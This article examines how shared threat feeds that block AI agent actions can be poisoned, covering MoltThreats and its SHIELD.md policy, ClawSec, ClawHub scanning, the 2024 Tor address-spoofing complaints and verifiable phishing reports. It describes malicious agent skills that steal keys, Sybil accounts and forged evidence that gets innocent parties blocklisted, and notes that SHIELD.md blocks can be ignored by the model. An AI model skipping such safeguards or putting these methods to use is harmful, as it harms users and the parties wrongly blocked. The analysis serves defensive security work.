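# Poisoning of shared detection feeds that block AI agent actions

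## How a shared feed comes to block an AI agent

A shared detection feed is a regularly updated list of threats that many contributors build and many subscribers use. Antivirus companies, mail providers and browser makers have relied on such lists for decades. When one contributor reports a malicious file, a server that sends spam or a fake bank page, subscribers can block it without being attacked first. But they are then acting on observations they did not make. In feed poisoning, someone exploits this by deliberately getting false entries added or true ones removed, and subscribers pick up the errors at their next update.

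Developers have recently begun to connect these feeds to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running tools, fetching pages or installing software. A security analyst can investigate a doubtful alert before acting on it, but the same alert makes an agent with a blocking rule stop working on its task.

### What an agent does when it acts

A language model only produces text. An agent combines the model with software that turns some of that text into actions. A typical example is Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its documentation lists the named tools the model can use, including one that runs shell commands, one that replaces text in files, and one that starts a second agent on part of the job. To act, the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software runs the tool and returns the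 result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. To install a program, the agent runs an install command in the shell, as a programmer would.

Checks that can stop an agent run after it requests an action and before the action is executed. Claude Code compares each request with permission rules set by the user, and it asks the user before many actions, including most shell commands. In auto mode, a classifier answers most of those prompts for the user. Users can also attach hooks, which are their own small programs that can block an action. A threat feed adds a check at the same point for whether the thing the agent is about to install, run or contact is on a list of known threats.

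Much of the feed-building so far has happened around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes actions across a user's apps and systems. According to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*, it was previously named Clawdbot and then Moltbot. That is why related tools have "Claw" or "Molt" in their names. Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code, and many get them from a public marketplace, ClawHub. A skill runs with access to the agent's tools and the user's data, so a malicious one can steal information or run commands, as OpenClaw acknowledged when it announced security scanning for the marketplace. According to HOL's *AI agent security threat report* (2026), an attack campaign called ClawHavoc came to light in February 2026 with the disclosure of 341 malicious skills, and skills with the same delivery pattern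 were still appearing in May.

### Indicators and the five stages of a feed

Software detects threats by looking for exact matches to indicators, because it cannot detect malice directly. An indicator is a checkable mark of a threat, such as a domain, an IP address, the name of a piece of software, or a file hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents change. Indicators are quick to check, but they are only a proxy for malice, and the same domain, or the same word in a name, can belong to somebody harmless.

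Five stages lie between an event somewhere in the world and a refusal on a subscriber's machine:

1. Observation. A sensor, a scanner, a person or an agent picks up something that looks like an attack.
2. Report. The observer sends a description to the feed, normally with indicators.
3. Curation. Automatic checks, human reviewers or both decide whether the report becomes a published entry.
4. Distribution. Subscribers fetch the updated list, on a schedule or at the moment they need it.
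5. Enforcement. The subscriber's software compares an action with the list, then lets the action pass, asks somebody, or stops it.

An error can enter at any stage. Curation is the only stage dedicated to catching errors, and distribution and enforcement mostly pass them on.

The harm from a wrong entry depends heavily on the last stage. Tigera's *Global threat feed* documentation describes two ways that Calico Cloud, a network-security product, can use a feed of IP addresses. An operator can have it check the network logs for the listed addresses, in which case a wrong entry produces a false alert and takes up some of an analyst's time. The operator can also copy the same feed into the network's policy, where it works as a "dynamically-updating deny-list". A wrong entry can then cut off traffic without anyone reviewing it first.

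A blocklist holds items to refuse, and an allowlist holds items to accept without further checks. Wrongful blocking occurs when a feed lists a legitimate item as a threat, so subscribers cannot use it. Wrongful clearing occurs when a check accepts a malicious item as safe, or when a feed's maintainers remove such an item from a blocklist. The broader term "false positive" covers any harmless item that a check flags as malicious, whether by mistake or through manipulation.

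People tend to notice a wrongful block, because it stops somebody's work and that person complains, but a wrongful clearance goes unnoticed until the attack succeeds, and perhaps for a while after that. Curators cannot reduce both harms by demanding more proof before they list an item, because that keeps more real threats off the list as well as more harmless items.

### MoltThreats: from report to entry

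PromptIntel's *MoltThreats* is a shared detection feed made for AI agents. An agent's owner installs it as a skill, and the agent can then report threats it meets, fetch the published list and apply the protections in it. Thomas Roccia, whom the security training organisation SANS describes as a longtime Microsoft threat researcher, published the skill on the ClawHub marketplace on 3 February 2026. Few people use it; by mid-2026, ClawHub showed 3,085 downloads but only eight current installations. The feed is useful to study because PromptIntel has documented nearly every step between a threat report and a stopped agent.

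A report has eight required parts: a title, a category, a severity, a confidence figure, a fingerprint, a description, a list of indicators and a recommendation for other agents. The eleven categories include malicious skills, fraud, and attacks through MCP servers, which are outside services that agents connect to using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Severity runs from low to critical. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and PromptIntel tells reporters to reserve 0.9 and above for what they observed directly and to use 0.5 to 0.7 for suspicious but unclear behaviour. The fingerprint identifies a pattern of behaviour, however the reporter describes it. Reporters can also add the name of the offending item, the actions it attempted and a sample of its code.

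The most important part is the recommendation, which PromptIntel describes as "the instruction other agents will execute to protect themselves". It starts with BLOCK, APPROVE or LOG, followed by a condition, such as that a skill has a certain name or that the agent is about to contact a certain domain. APPROVE means that the agent must ask its user for approval, not that the item is safe. PromptIntel rejects vague advice such as "be careful". Contributors to MoltThreats draft a response as well as reporting the threat, whereas an ordinary list of bad addresses leaves the response to its subscribers. The MoltThreats curators therefore have to judge both whether the threat is real and whether the rule catches that threat and nothing else.

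PromptIntel's own sample report shows why the second question matters. It describes a fake weather tool that steals API keys, the secret codes that give a program access to an online account, and sends them to a public service that programmers use to inspect test messages. The report lists the service's domain as an indicator. This is accurate, since the thief in the example did use the domain, but many programmers use the service legitimately, and a rule blocking the whole domain would stop their agents too.

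Before an agent can report a threat, a human has to create an account and generate the key that identifies the agent. Each key allows at most twenty reports a day. Before sending a report, the agent must fetch the current feed, check that the threat is not already there, and get its user's explicit approval.

PromptIntel then curates the reports in a fixed order. It merges reports that share a fingerprint, requires that more than one agent has observed the same behaviour, and evaluates the confidence figures and the spread of the reports over time. Human maintainers review and verify the remaining reports before any entry appears in the feed. PromptIntel states, "Agents never consume raw reports directly". It also keeps a reputation score for each reporting agent and raises the score when it accepts that agent's reports.

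The documentation gives no figure for how many agents must agree, or for what spread of time counts in a report's favour. Requiring several observers clearly helps against honest error, because if one agent misreads a harmless program, the others probably will not misread it in the same way. It helps against someone who wants a false entry only to the extent that the observers are separate parties with separate evidence. The other checks therefore depend on the human maintainers.

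### SHIELD.md and the decision to stop

A subscribing agent fetches the feed every 48 hours. Each entry lists an action, the condition that triggers it, the indicators, an expiry date and whether the maintainers have withdrawn the entry. The agent copies the live entries into a local file, SHIELD.md, which then governs what it may do. The file's format is defined in nova-hunting's *shield.md* specification, now at version 0.1. Most of the file is fixed text that explains to the model how to reach a decision. Only the list of active threats at the end changes between updates. The model loads at most 25 of these threats at once because it can take in a limited amount of text, and it prioritizes blocking entries of high or critical severity.

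The policy applies whenever the agent is about to install or run a skill, call a tool, connect to an MCP server, send something over the network, or read a secret such as a password. Before each one, the agent must write a decision record stating the action it will take, the kind of event, the threat that matched, what exactly matched, and a one-sentence reason. To find a match, the agent first checks that the threat's category suits the event, then tests the condition in the recommendation. If that finds no match, it may look for exact values in the entry's title and description. It must not infer anything the text doesn't state.

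A matching entry can lead to one of three outcomes. If it calls for a block, the agent stops at once, uses no tools or network connections, and prints a fixed message that identifies the threat and the match. If it requires approval, the agent asks the user one yes-or-no question and waits. If it calls only for a log, the agent carries on as normal, as it does when nothing matches. When several entries match the same event, a block overrides a request for approval, which overrides a log. If the model is uncertain, it asks the user.

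None of the three actions means "trust this item", and the order of priority prevents a log entry from cancelling a block. So a false entry in MoltThreats can stop or interrupt harmless work, but it cannot mark something malicious as safe. The feed can wrongly clear a malicious item only if the maintainers reject a true report or withdraw a true entry, so that the agent finds no match and continues.

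If an entry's confidence is 0.85 or higher, the agent applies the entry's action as written. Below 0.85, the agent asks the user instead, unless the entry calls for a block and has critical severity, in which case the agent still blocks.

| Action in the entry | Severity | Confidence 0.85 or more | Confidence below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Critical | Stop | Stop |
| Block | High, medium or low | Stop | Ask the user |
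| Require approval | Any | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| Log | Any | Continue | Ask the user |

For critical blocks, the confidence figure makes no difference. This is probably because a missed attack on passwords or money does more harm than an interrupted task, so a weak suspicion is enough. That choice is defensible, and fire alarms are designed on the same principle. But it means the user isn't asked in the cases where a mistaken entry is most disruptive, so human review before publication has to catch those mistakes. The bottom row is odder, because an uncertain log entry interrupts the user while a certain one does not.

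The agent must ask its user for explicit confirmation before it applies a blocking rule for the first time. After that, it may fetch updates and enforce new blocks without asking again, as long as it tells the user what it has added. The user therefore consents mostly to entries that do not exist yet. If the user later withdraws consent, the agent asks wherever it would have blocked an action. The user can also turn off automatic enforcement altogether. Log and approval entries need no prior consent. PromptIntel recommends that owners start with logging, then move to asking, and then to blocking.

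Outside reviews have found the arrangement broader than it first appears. A scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA produced the five findings in ClawHub's *MoltThreats* audit, all of medium severity. The skill declares that it takes no autonomous actions, yet its instructions call for an update every two days and for automatic protections after the first consent. Besides SHIELD.md, it directs the agent to edit core files that shape all of its later behaviour. The update routine replaces everything below the heading of the threat list, so a user would lose any notes or extra safety rules kept there. A separate automated review on ClawHub's *MoltThreats* page advises owners to consider whether they want an outside feed to have the power to stop tool calls, network requests and access to secrets, and, if they do, to set up a way of overriding false positives.

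A block under SHIELD.md currently depends on the language model's compliance, because SHIELD.md is text that the model reads along with its other instructions, and nothing outside the model enforces it. The first limitation that nova-hunting lists is "No hard enforcement; policy can be ignored by the model." Compliance varies between runs and between models, and the model may not see everything that a tool does internally. The project describes version 0 as early guardrails against accidents and explicitly not as a security boundary. A planned version 1 would move enforcement into software outside the model while keeping the entries and the three actions the same. This would make true entries far more useful, but false entries would also take effect every time, whereas today a model might overlook them.

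### One entry followed to the end

Suppose a user asks an agent to try recipe-box-sync, an imaginary skill advertised as a way to copy recipes between apps. While it runs, the skill reads the file where the user keeps passwords and tries to send the contents to an unrelated server. The agent drafts a report with the category "skill", high severity and a confidence of 0.95, since it observed the behaviour directly. It recommends blocking any skill named recipe-box-sync. The user reads the draft and approves it. Over the next few days, two other agents with different owners report the same behaviour. PromptIntel merges the reports, a maintainer examines the skill and confirms the theft, and the entry goes out at noon on a Monday.

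A second user's agent last fetched the feed at nine that morning. Its next update is on Wednesday at nine, so the entry has no effect for this user for 45 hours. On Wednesday the agent copies the entry into SHIELD.md and mentions the new protection. On Thursday the user asks for help with a pile of recipes, and the agent picks recipe-box-sync from the marketplace. Before installing it, the agent writes its decision record. The event is a skill installation, the category fits, and the skill's name matches the entry's exactly. The confidence exceeds 0.85, so the block stands, and the user agreed to blocking weeks ago. The agent prints "Blocked. Threat matched: 104. Match: skill.name=recipe-box-sync." and stops.

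Now suppose the skill was legitimate and all three reports were wrong. If the maintainer misses this, every later step runs exactly as before. The agent prints the same line, so its user cannot tell that the entry is wrong, and the skill's developer loses users and may not learn why. When the maintainer notices the error and withdraws the entry, the correction spreads no faster than the error did, so the second agent may keep refusing the skill for up to another 48 hours.

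If the rule blocked any skill whose name *contains* "recipe", it would stop many harmless skills as well as the malicious one, even if nobody had manipulated the feed. If the maintainer had wrongly rejected the three true reports, Thursday's installation would have gone ahead, because an agent continues when it finds no match.

### Other community feeds

ClawSec, an open-source project of the security company Prompt Security, takes reports from the public through a template on the software-hosting site GitHub. The reporter states the severity, the type of threat and the skills affected. A maintainer reviews the report and, if it holds up, labels it as approved. The advisory is then published automatically and becomes available to every subscribed agent. Prompt Security's *ClawSec Feed* also includes records from the US National Vulnerability Database and provisional advisories from GitHub.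 A forger would have no obvious way to plant a false advisory through the official vulnerability records, so ClawSec's own review matters most for the community reports.

ClawSec differs from MoltThreats mainly in enforcement, because it leaves the decision to remove a skill to the user. An advisory lists the affected versions of a skill and a recommended action, such as immediate removal. The agent compares that list with its installed skills, and ClawHub's *clawsec-feed* instructs it to notify its user immediately of critical matters and at the next conversation of minor ones. A companion package, Prompt Security's *clawsec-suite*, can recommend removing a malicious skill but requires the user's explicit approval first. In its security scan of May 2026, ClawHub likewise advises owners to treat advisories "as prompts for review rather than automatic instructions" (*clawsec-feed*, 2026).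 A false advisory therefore causes a needless alarm, and becomes a wrongful block only if a person believes it and acts. The weakness of this design is that people tire of alerts and start to approve removals out of habit.

A third project, ThreatNet, relies more on statistics. ThreatNet's *clawdhub1 Is Active. Nobody Shared the Alert* (2026) describes a database where services can submit threat reports and check samples. Software compares the wording of each new report with earlier ones and flags a pair as duplicate or related when their similarity exceeds 0.85. (This threshold is unrelated to the confidence threshold in SHIELD.md.) A second model predicts severity from eight features of a report, including trust in the reporter. A third component treats sudden bursts of reports as signs of an active campaign. On 8 February 2026, the site listed 15 active threats around OpenClaw and reported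 no coordination between the services that detect them.

ThreatNet returns matches and a severity, and leaves the decision to block to the calling program. Its quick-start instructions use a server on the developer's own computer, so it is better evidence of what people want to build than of a feed that many agents depend on. The burst detector counts similar reports within an hour, but a high count may mean either that many agents have met the same attack or that one party is sending all the reports, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

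### A marketplace check with many voices behind it

ClawHub's scanning is somewhere between a community feed and a company's own list. It uses VirusTotal, a Google service that shows verdicts from dozens of antivirus vendors. All 66 vendors rated the MoltThreats skill clean. When a developer publishes a skill, OpenClaw packs the files into a bundle, computes the bundle's hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of it, OpenClaw uploads the whole bundle. A Gemini language model then reads the instructions and code and summarises what the skill would actually do.

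If the model's verdict on a skill is benign, ClawHub approves the skill automatically. If the verdict is suspicious, the skill stays available with a warning, and if it is malicious, ClawHub blocks the download at once. ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily to catch any that become malicious later. Unlike MoltThreats, this kind of check can mark an item as benign, so a harmful item can be wrongly cleared by a benign verdict as well as by a missing one. OpenClaw expected some false positives at the start and gave publishers an address to write to. It also told users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, because malicious instructions in plain language trigger no virus signature.

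Two competent checks can reach different verdicts on the same item, as they did with MoltThreats. VirusTotal passed the skill on 12 May 2026, according to ClawHub's *MoltThreats* (2026), because its code and instructions consistently serve a defensive purpose. OpenClaw's own review marked it suspicious, with medium confidence, because its declared permissions did not match its instructions. Both statements are true, since VirusTotal looked for an attack and OpenClaw looked for a gap between what the publisher declared and what the skill does. An agent that always followed the harsher verdict would have refused to install a security feed that VirusTotal had found harmless.

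### Lists run by one company

Other lists accept no entries from outsiders. Before Claude Code's WebFetch tool retrieves a web page, it sends the host name to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist that the company maintains. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the tool does not send the rest of the address or the page's contents. The answer stays valid for five minutes, so new entries and corrections reach the agent almost at once, compared with the 48-hour cycle of MoltThreats. The check is on by default whichever cloud provider supplies the model, and a user can switch it off in the settings.

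Anthropic does not explain there how domains are added to the list or removed from it. An outside programmer who studied the tool guessed in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) that the list covers obviously malicious domains and may also take into account copyright and site owners' rules on automated visitors, but concluded that the exact rules are opaque. Because the check works on whole host names, it can block one bad page on a large shared site only by blocking everyone on that site.

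HOL Guard applies the same principle to software packages. It reviews packages that a coding agent is about to install, in tools including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and its maker, HOL, publishes the threat records it uses. In August 2026 HOL published ten records, two of critical severity and eight of high. Most concern packages in npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, including more than 140 from the AI framework Mastra that were compromised in June. In each record HOL states what remains uncertain and what the tool cannot do, and rates the tool's protection as partial. A check at installation can catch code that runs during installation, but it does little against code that runs only when the program is in use.

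HOL compiles the list alone, but the observations come from security companies. Seven of the ten records rely on Socket, two on Aikido and one on Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. HOL reviews the observations, and at least once it stopped publishing a figure, a later and higher count of ClawHavoc skills, when the original research page no longer supported it. A company's list therefore also has an observation stage and a report stage, but a handful of professional contributors supply the reports instead of anyone who wants to. This makes it harder for strangers to add false reports. However, fewer independent observers can catch an error by one of those firms, and a developer who is wrongly blocked has to persuade the company without a public record of a vote or discussion to cite.

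### Moltbook and the public record of attacks

All ten campaigns in HOL's records used malicious packages or skills, which are the kind of threat that feeds exist to report. None of the attackers planted a false entry in a feed or had a true one removed.

An episode at Moltbook in early 2026 comes closer to the subject, although Moltbook is a social site and not a threat feed. Agents post there while humans watch, and it had 1.5 million registered agents soon after its launch. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, or some 88 agents per person. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, could register a million agents in minutes. "No one is checking what is real and what is not", Nagli said. Wiz also found that anyone who came across a single key in the code of the site's web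 pages could get into its main database, impersonate well-known agents and rewrite their posts.

The episode shows that one party can be behind many agents, though Nolan describes no false threat report and no agent that refused legitimate work because of one. Accounts that one party controls but presents as separate people are called Sybil accounts, and they were very easy to create on Moltbook. A feed that requires several agents to observe the same behaviour therefore needs some assurance that different parties are behind them. MoltThreats requires a human to create each key and has human maintainers review the evidence, whereas Moltbook did neither for its posts.

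## Forged evidence that makes honest sensors report the wrong party

A feed can publish false entries even if all its contributors are known to be separate and honest, because an attacker can fake what they observe. If the attacker sends a network sensor a message under another party's address, the sensor logs that address, and its owner passes on an accurate copy of the log and so reports a party that did nothing. Requiring several observers, as MoltThreats does, does not help if the same forgery reaches all of them.

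The best-documented case is an attack on Tor in the autumn of 2024. Tor is an anonymity network that passes encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteer-run servers called relays. No AI agents took part, but false reports from sensors led to enforcement, and some relay operators lost their servers.

### The false complaints against Tor

On 20 October 2024, the operators of Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays, began receiving complaints that their machines were scanning other networks. According to *Defending the Tor network*, by the Tor Project's community team lead, gus (2024), someone was sending connection requests to machines around the internet with Tor servers' addresses forged as the sender. The recipients' software automatically complained to the hosting companies listed in the address records, including OVH and Hetzner. gus thought the aim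 was to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists.

Very little traffic was enough to prompt an abuse complaint. The Tor Project's public ticket *Dir auths getting abuse complaints about port 22 scanning* records one complaint about a directory authority that listed roughly one connection every several hours. Hetzner forwarded another about nine attempts in two days.

Pierre Bourdon, a software engineer in Zurich who publishes as delroth (2024), received a complaint at one in the morning on 29 October. Its log listed 25 refused connections from his server to a stranger's network in a little over an hour, all to the port for remote logins, which normally means malware. Bourdon searched the machine for an hour or two and watched its traffic from outside the virtual machine, where malware inside could not hide it, but found nothing. He then noticed that machines he had never contacted were sending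 his server connection refusals, which meant that they were answering requests somebody else had sent under its address. His relays in Japan and at home, which used different providers, were receiving the same stray replies.

Other operators added evidence in Bourdon's mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024). One had eleven addresses at Hetzner, three of them running relays, and received complaints about only those three. Another operator's case is about the closest the affair offers to a controlled experiment. He blocked all traffic from his server to the complaining network on 30 October and still received a complaint about connections on 3 November.

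Many of the complaints came from one small security company, WatchDogCyberDefense, although the ticket also names CERT.br, Brazil's incident-response team, and a third sender. Bourdon (2024) wrote in a message to network operators, *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, that the company complained to the owner of every address from which a connection request seemed to come, without trying to filter out forged ones. The company told him it had logged 1.3 billion attacks in a day. It also said that it looked addresses up in VirusTotal and treated a bad record there as confirmation that the machine was infected. In a forum discussion, *Someone is attacking Tor right now*, another operator said a company had sent him a VirusTotal page as proof after he explained that the traffic was forged. Such a record is not independent evidence if it stems from the same forged packets.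 WatchDogCyberDefense later said it had started working on a way to identify forged addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*.

The consequences of the complaints for an operator depended almost entirely on the hosting company. Hetzner forwarded them automatically but told Bourdon that it did not usually act on reports like these. Vultr closed one operator's four tickets without further action. Ionos locked the account of an operator called Marie, who lost ten servers, though Marie later acknowledged that renting thirteen of the cheapest machines might itself have looked like abuse. The worst account comes from George Hartley, in the same thread. His data centre cut off his server without telling him, unplugged it, and refused to reconnect the power until he pointed the staff to the mailing list. The relay was down for about 72 hours. *Censorship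 Attack against the Tor network* (2024), by Osservatorio Nessuno, a non-profit that supports Tor, reports that providers usually take a server down after a few notices, mostly without an appeal.

On 7 November the Tor Project announced that the source of the packets had been found and shut down, with help from the research group InterSecLab and from GreyNoise, a company that records scanning traffic across the internet. By gus's account, the attack took a few relays offline temporarily and had no effect on Tor's users. The lack of effect on users is easy to believe, since Tor has thousands of relays and can route around missing ones, but the number of relays affected is less certain. In the replies to gus's update *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024), one operator pointed out that most relay operators are not on the mailing list and asked for a count, which nobody supplied.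 Several operators also reported forged packets after the announced shutdown. Some of that may have been ordinary traffic, as another participant suggested, and hosting companies were certainly still processing late complaints. The Tor Project did not say publicly who the attacker was.

Bourdon was surprised that he had never heard of such an attack. Something similar had happened in February 2020, though apparently as a by-product of a DDoS attack. *TCP-AMP DDoS Attack* (Octolus Development, 2020) described floods of traffic in which the attacker forged the victim's address so that other machines would overwhelm the victim with replies. The owners of those machines then reported the victim for port scanning, its addresses ended up on large blocklists, and OVH threatened to remove the victim from its network.

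### Blacklisting by proxy

Wendy Nather, then research director for enterprise security at the analyst firm 451 Research, had foreseen the deliberate version in a column for Dark Reading, a security news site. She imagined monitoring systems that automatically block addresses based on threat feeds, and asked why anyone would attack a victim directly when they could use scores of feeds to do it. She called this a "reflective reputation attack, or blacklisting by proxy". The victim would then have to get itself removed from each feed separately.

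Nather argued that the more automatically a system responds to a rating, the faster its owner must be able to change that response when new data arrive. She had seen organisations unable to send email for hours or days because they could not convince an anti-spam vendor that it had made a mistake, or that they had since cleaned up a real infection. MoltThreats updates every 48 hours, which is slow by this standard.

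Fast correction shortens the damage but doesn't stop the false entry from being published. To prevent publication, a curator has to separate two claims that a log entry tends to conflate: that a packet bearing a certain address arrived, which is all the sensor observed, and that the machine at that address sent it.

### What an address proves

Every packet on the internet carries a source address, which the sender's software fills in and can forge, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. A network provider can check that packets leaving a customer's line bear that customer's addresses. Internet engineers have recommended this check since 1998, in a document known as BCP 38, but some providers still don't apply it. The check is impractical further along the route, because large carriers legitimately pass on packets from everywhere. CAIDA's *Spoofer*, a research project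 that measures how vulnerable networks are to this kind of forgery, has lost its funding and now depends on donations.

Forging an address has a cost, though. Any reply goes to the real holder of the address, so the forger can send but cannot hear the answer. This makes a completed connection much better evidence than an attempted one. TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and remote logins, opens a connection in three steps:

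1. The caller sends a request to connect.
2. The server replies, and includes a number that it has just picked.
3. The caller confirms that number, and the two sides can exchange data.

A forger never sees the number in step 2, so they cannot easily complete step 3. Active Countermeasures' *TOR Network DOS Attack* shows that the real holder of the address instead receives a reply to a request it never made and answers with a reset, which ends the exchange.

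The opening request looks the same in both cases. Active Countermeasures, a security company, gives several reasons why some list maintainers don't wait for the third step. A maintainer may receive only addresses from a contributor, or may see only the opening requests. Even with all the packets, matching them takes a lot of memory and processing time on a busy link.

AbuseIPDB, a public database to which anyone can report hostile addresses, deals with this problem by restricting what people may report. Its *Reporting Policy* allows reports of a TCP connection only if the connection completed all three steps of the opening handshake. It bars reports of UDP traffic because UDP has no such handshake. AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that someone who reports a flood of opening requests is probably reporting an innocent address. The *Reporting Policy* also bars reports based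 on AbuseIPDB's own score for an address, which it calls circular logic.

The rule would have excluded the forged connection attempts against Tor if reporters had followed it. But the policy asks for a written description of the attack, and a description can be wrong or invented. One participant in the Tor thread asked how many of the complaints were entirely made up, since someone can file a false report without forging packets. The three-step test therefore helps careful reporters avoid blaming the wrong party, but the feed can't use it to tell honest reporters from dishonest ones.

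A completed connection shows only that a machine reachable at that address took part, which is less than people often assume. It doesn't show who controlled the machine, which may belong to the victim of a break-in, or whether the same person will have the address next week. Nather illustrated this with her own laptop, which gets a different address in a café, at the office and at her brother's house, each with a reputation unrelated to her.

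Even so, separating unverified addresses from verified ones removes a lot of doubtful data. In one week of March 2026, GreyNoise saw 242,666 new addresses, all registered to Hong Kong, apparently scanning the internet. Only 702 completed a connection, and GreyNoise classed 362 of those as malicious. It labels addresses that don't complete a connection "spoofable" because it hasn't confirmed that the traffic came from them. GreyNoise doesn't know what the traffic was for, and it may not have been an attempt to discredit anyone. But a feed that counted every address would have included about 345 unverified addresses for each verified one.

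Bad reports harm the owner of the address they name, and they also make accurate reports more likely to be ignored. Matt Corallo, replying to Bourdon's plea, wrote that large hosting companies get so many worthless automatic complaints that they can no longer investigate them properly. Corallo (2024) had started discarding mail from any network that did not answer requests for more information. This is a sensible defence for one administrator, but it means that true complaints from those networks go unread.

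### A valid certificate revoked on a fake key

In the Tor case, the hosting companies could test little, because a log of connection requests contains nothing that distinguishes a real sender from a forged one. Sometimes the evidence does contain something the recipient can check. In *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*, the security researcher Böck (2017) tested whether certificate authorities run such checks.

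A certificate authority vouches for a website by signing a certificate that ties its domain to a public key. The site's owner keeps the matching private key secret, because anyone who obtains it can pose as the site. Industry rules therefore require the authority to revoke the certificate (declare it invalid) within 24 hours of learning that the key has leaked. Like a blocklist entry, a revocation is one party's decision that makes other people's software refuse the site, and it can start with a report from a stranger.

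Böck registered two domains, ordered free test certificates for them from Symantec and Comodo, and reported to each company that the private key had leaked. He submitted fake keys along with several real leaked keys he had found online. Comodo replied that something was wrong with the key, but Symantec revoked the certificate.

Multiplying two numbers would have exposed the fake. Böck used an RSA key, whose public part includes a large number N. N is the product of two primes, p and q, which only the private key reveals. A private key file normally also contains a copy of the public key. Böck's fakes combined the right public part with unrelated private values, so they would pass a comparison of the public parts, but multiplying p by q would not give N. For example, suppose the certificate gives N as 3,233. The real private key contains 61 and 53, whose product is 3,233, while a fake might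 contain 47 and 71, whose product is 3,337. Finding the true p and q from a full-sized N is infeasible, at least for an ordinary computer, so nobody can pass this test without the real key.

A second check is to sign a message with the supposed private key and see whether the certificate's public key verifies the signature. This works because it tests the report's allegation that this key can act for this site.

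The experiment involved one certificate at each of two companies, so it can't show how often authorities made the mistake. Faulty guidance and software may help explain why they would make it. When Böck searched for instructions on matching a key to a certificate, almost all the guides he found recommended comparing only the public parts, which is inadequate. One of these guides came from Comodo, whose staff had evidently not followed it. A standard function in OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, made the same inadequate comparison, and its documentation listed this under known bugs.

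Symantec's handling of the correction was arguably worse than the original error. Böck told the company under his own name that the key was invalid. Then, writing as the domain's owner, he asked why his certificate had been revoked. Symantec told him that his private key had been compromised. A real owner would have spent the day looking for a leak that never happened, as Bourdon spent the night looking for malware.

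### Phishing reports that a third party can check

A report of a leaked key is unusually easy to verify because the key itself is the proof. Most other reports describe an event that is over by the time a curator reads about it. Phishing reports are particularly hard to verify because many fake sites use cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to visitors who look like security scanners and the malicious page only to likely victims. A curator who follows up a report may see nothing wrong, and must then either trust the reporter or drop the matter.

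The Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit that works against cryptocurrency theft, was receiving an overwhelming number of reports about sites whose names alone looked malicious. But legitimate domains sometimes look just as suspicious, and SEAL (2025) concluded that relying on names was "a sure path to false positives". In October 2025 it introduced verifiable phishing reports, in which a reporter submits the content the site served, with cryptographic proof that the reporter did not make it up.

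An ordinary saved copy of the visit can't supply that proof because of how TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, works. The server first presents its certificate and signs its part of a key exchange, which shows the visitor that they have reached the domain's real server. From then on, both sides encrypt everything with the same shared key. Since the visitor also has that key, they could have forged the server's messages, so the saved copy is good evidence only to the person who made it.

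SEAL lets a reporter see the suspect site's page without holding the key needed to forge it. The reporter's computer opens the connection to the site and carries the traffic, but a separate attestation server does all the encrypting and decrypting and checks the site's certificate. When the visit ends, the server signs a statement that covers a hash of the entire exchange, the certificates it received and other details. SEAL then verifies the signature and looks for malicious content in what the site sent. Because a real user made the visit, it is much harder for the site to detect when to hide malicious content.

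The weak point is the attestation server, which SEAL says "is assumed to be trusted". An existing system, TLSNotary, requires less trust because it splits the cryptographic work between the user and a notary, who must cooperate. The notary cannot insert false text and can read the page only if the user reveals it. SEAL rejected TLSNotary because it needs heavy computation and produces proofs about ten times the size of the data. A week later, SEAL (2025) announced its partnerships and wrote that it could now process reports "automatically and trustlessly". Subscribers indeed no longer have to trust the reporter, but they still have to trust whoever runs the attestation server.

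Those partners are the cryptocurrency wallets MetaMask, Phantom and Backpack, and WalletConnect, which links wallets to other applications. Attested reports now feed the warnings their users see. Before, a team of researchers had to check each submission by hand. SEAL did not say how many reports it had processed or how many sites it had wrongly listed, so for now the case for the method rests on its design, which is sound against forged content.

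An attestation establishes only what a server with a valid certificate for a domain sent to one visitor at one time. SEAL judges separately whether the content is malicious. If someone breaks into a bakery's website and adds a fake login page, the attestation will be accurate and the bakery will be on the list, perhaps for some time after the owner has removed the page. A valid certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) reported on sites whose genuine certificates proved only that the visitor had reached the domain in the address bar.

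### Which agent reports could carry proof

MoltThreats does not request a signed record of what the agent received, so a report contains only the agent's own account of events and any code sample. Existing methods could provide stronger evidence for some kinds of agent report.

| What the agent reports | What another party could check | What rests on the reporter's word |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious skill or package | The file itself, identified by its hash | Where the agent got the file |
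| A web page with a fake login or hostile instructions | An attested record of the visit | Anything the agent did afterwards |
| A harmful response from a remote MCP server | An attested record, if the connection uses TLS | Anything the agent did afterwards |
| What a skill did while running | A repeat run of the same file | Behaviour that does not recur |
| A hostile connection from some address | Usually nothing beyond the agent's own log | That the connection took place and was completed |

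Files are the easiest evidence to check. A maintainer who has the same file can examine it regardless of who sent it, and an attested download could show that the marketplace served that version. Web pages and remote tools are the next easiest. Agents may have an advantage over people here, because software already handles their connections and could route a suspicious one through an attestation server. This would reduce privacy, since under SEAL's design the server can read the whole exchange, which for an agent might include a customer's data or account keys.

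Reports about a skill's behaviour are harder to verify. A maintainer can reproduce a password theft that happens every time the skill runs, but a skill may steal only on certain days, or only on a machine with something worth stealing. A repeat run may then show no theft even though the report was true, and a curator who insisted on reproducible proof would wrongly clear a malicious skill.

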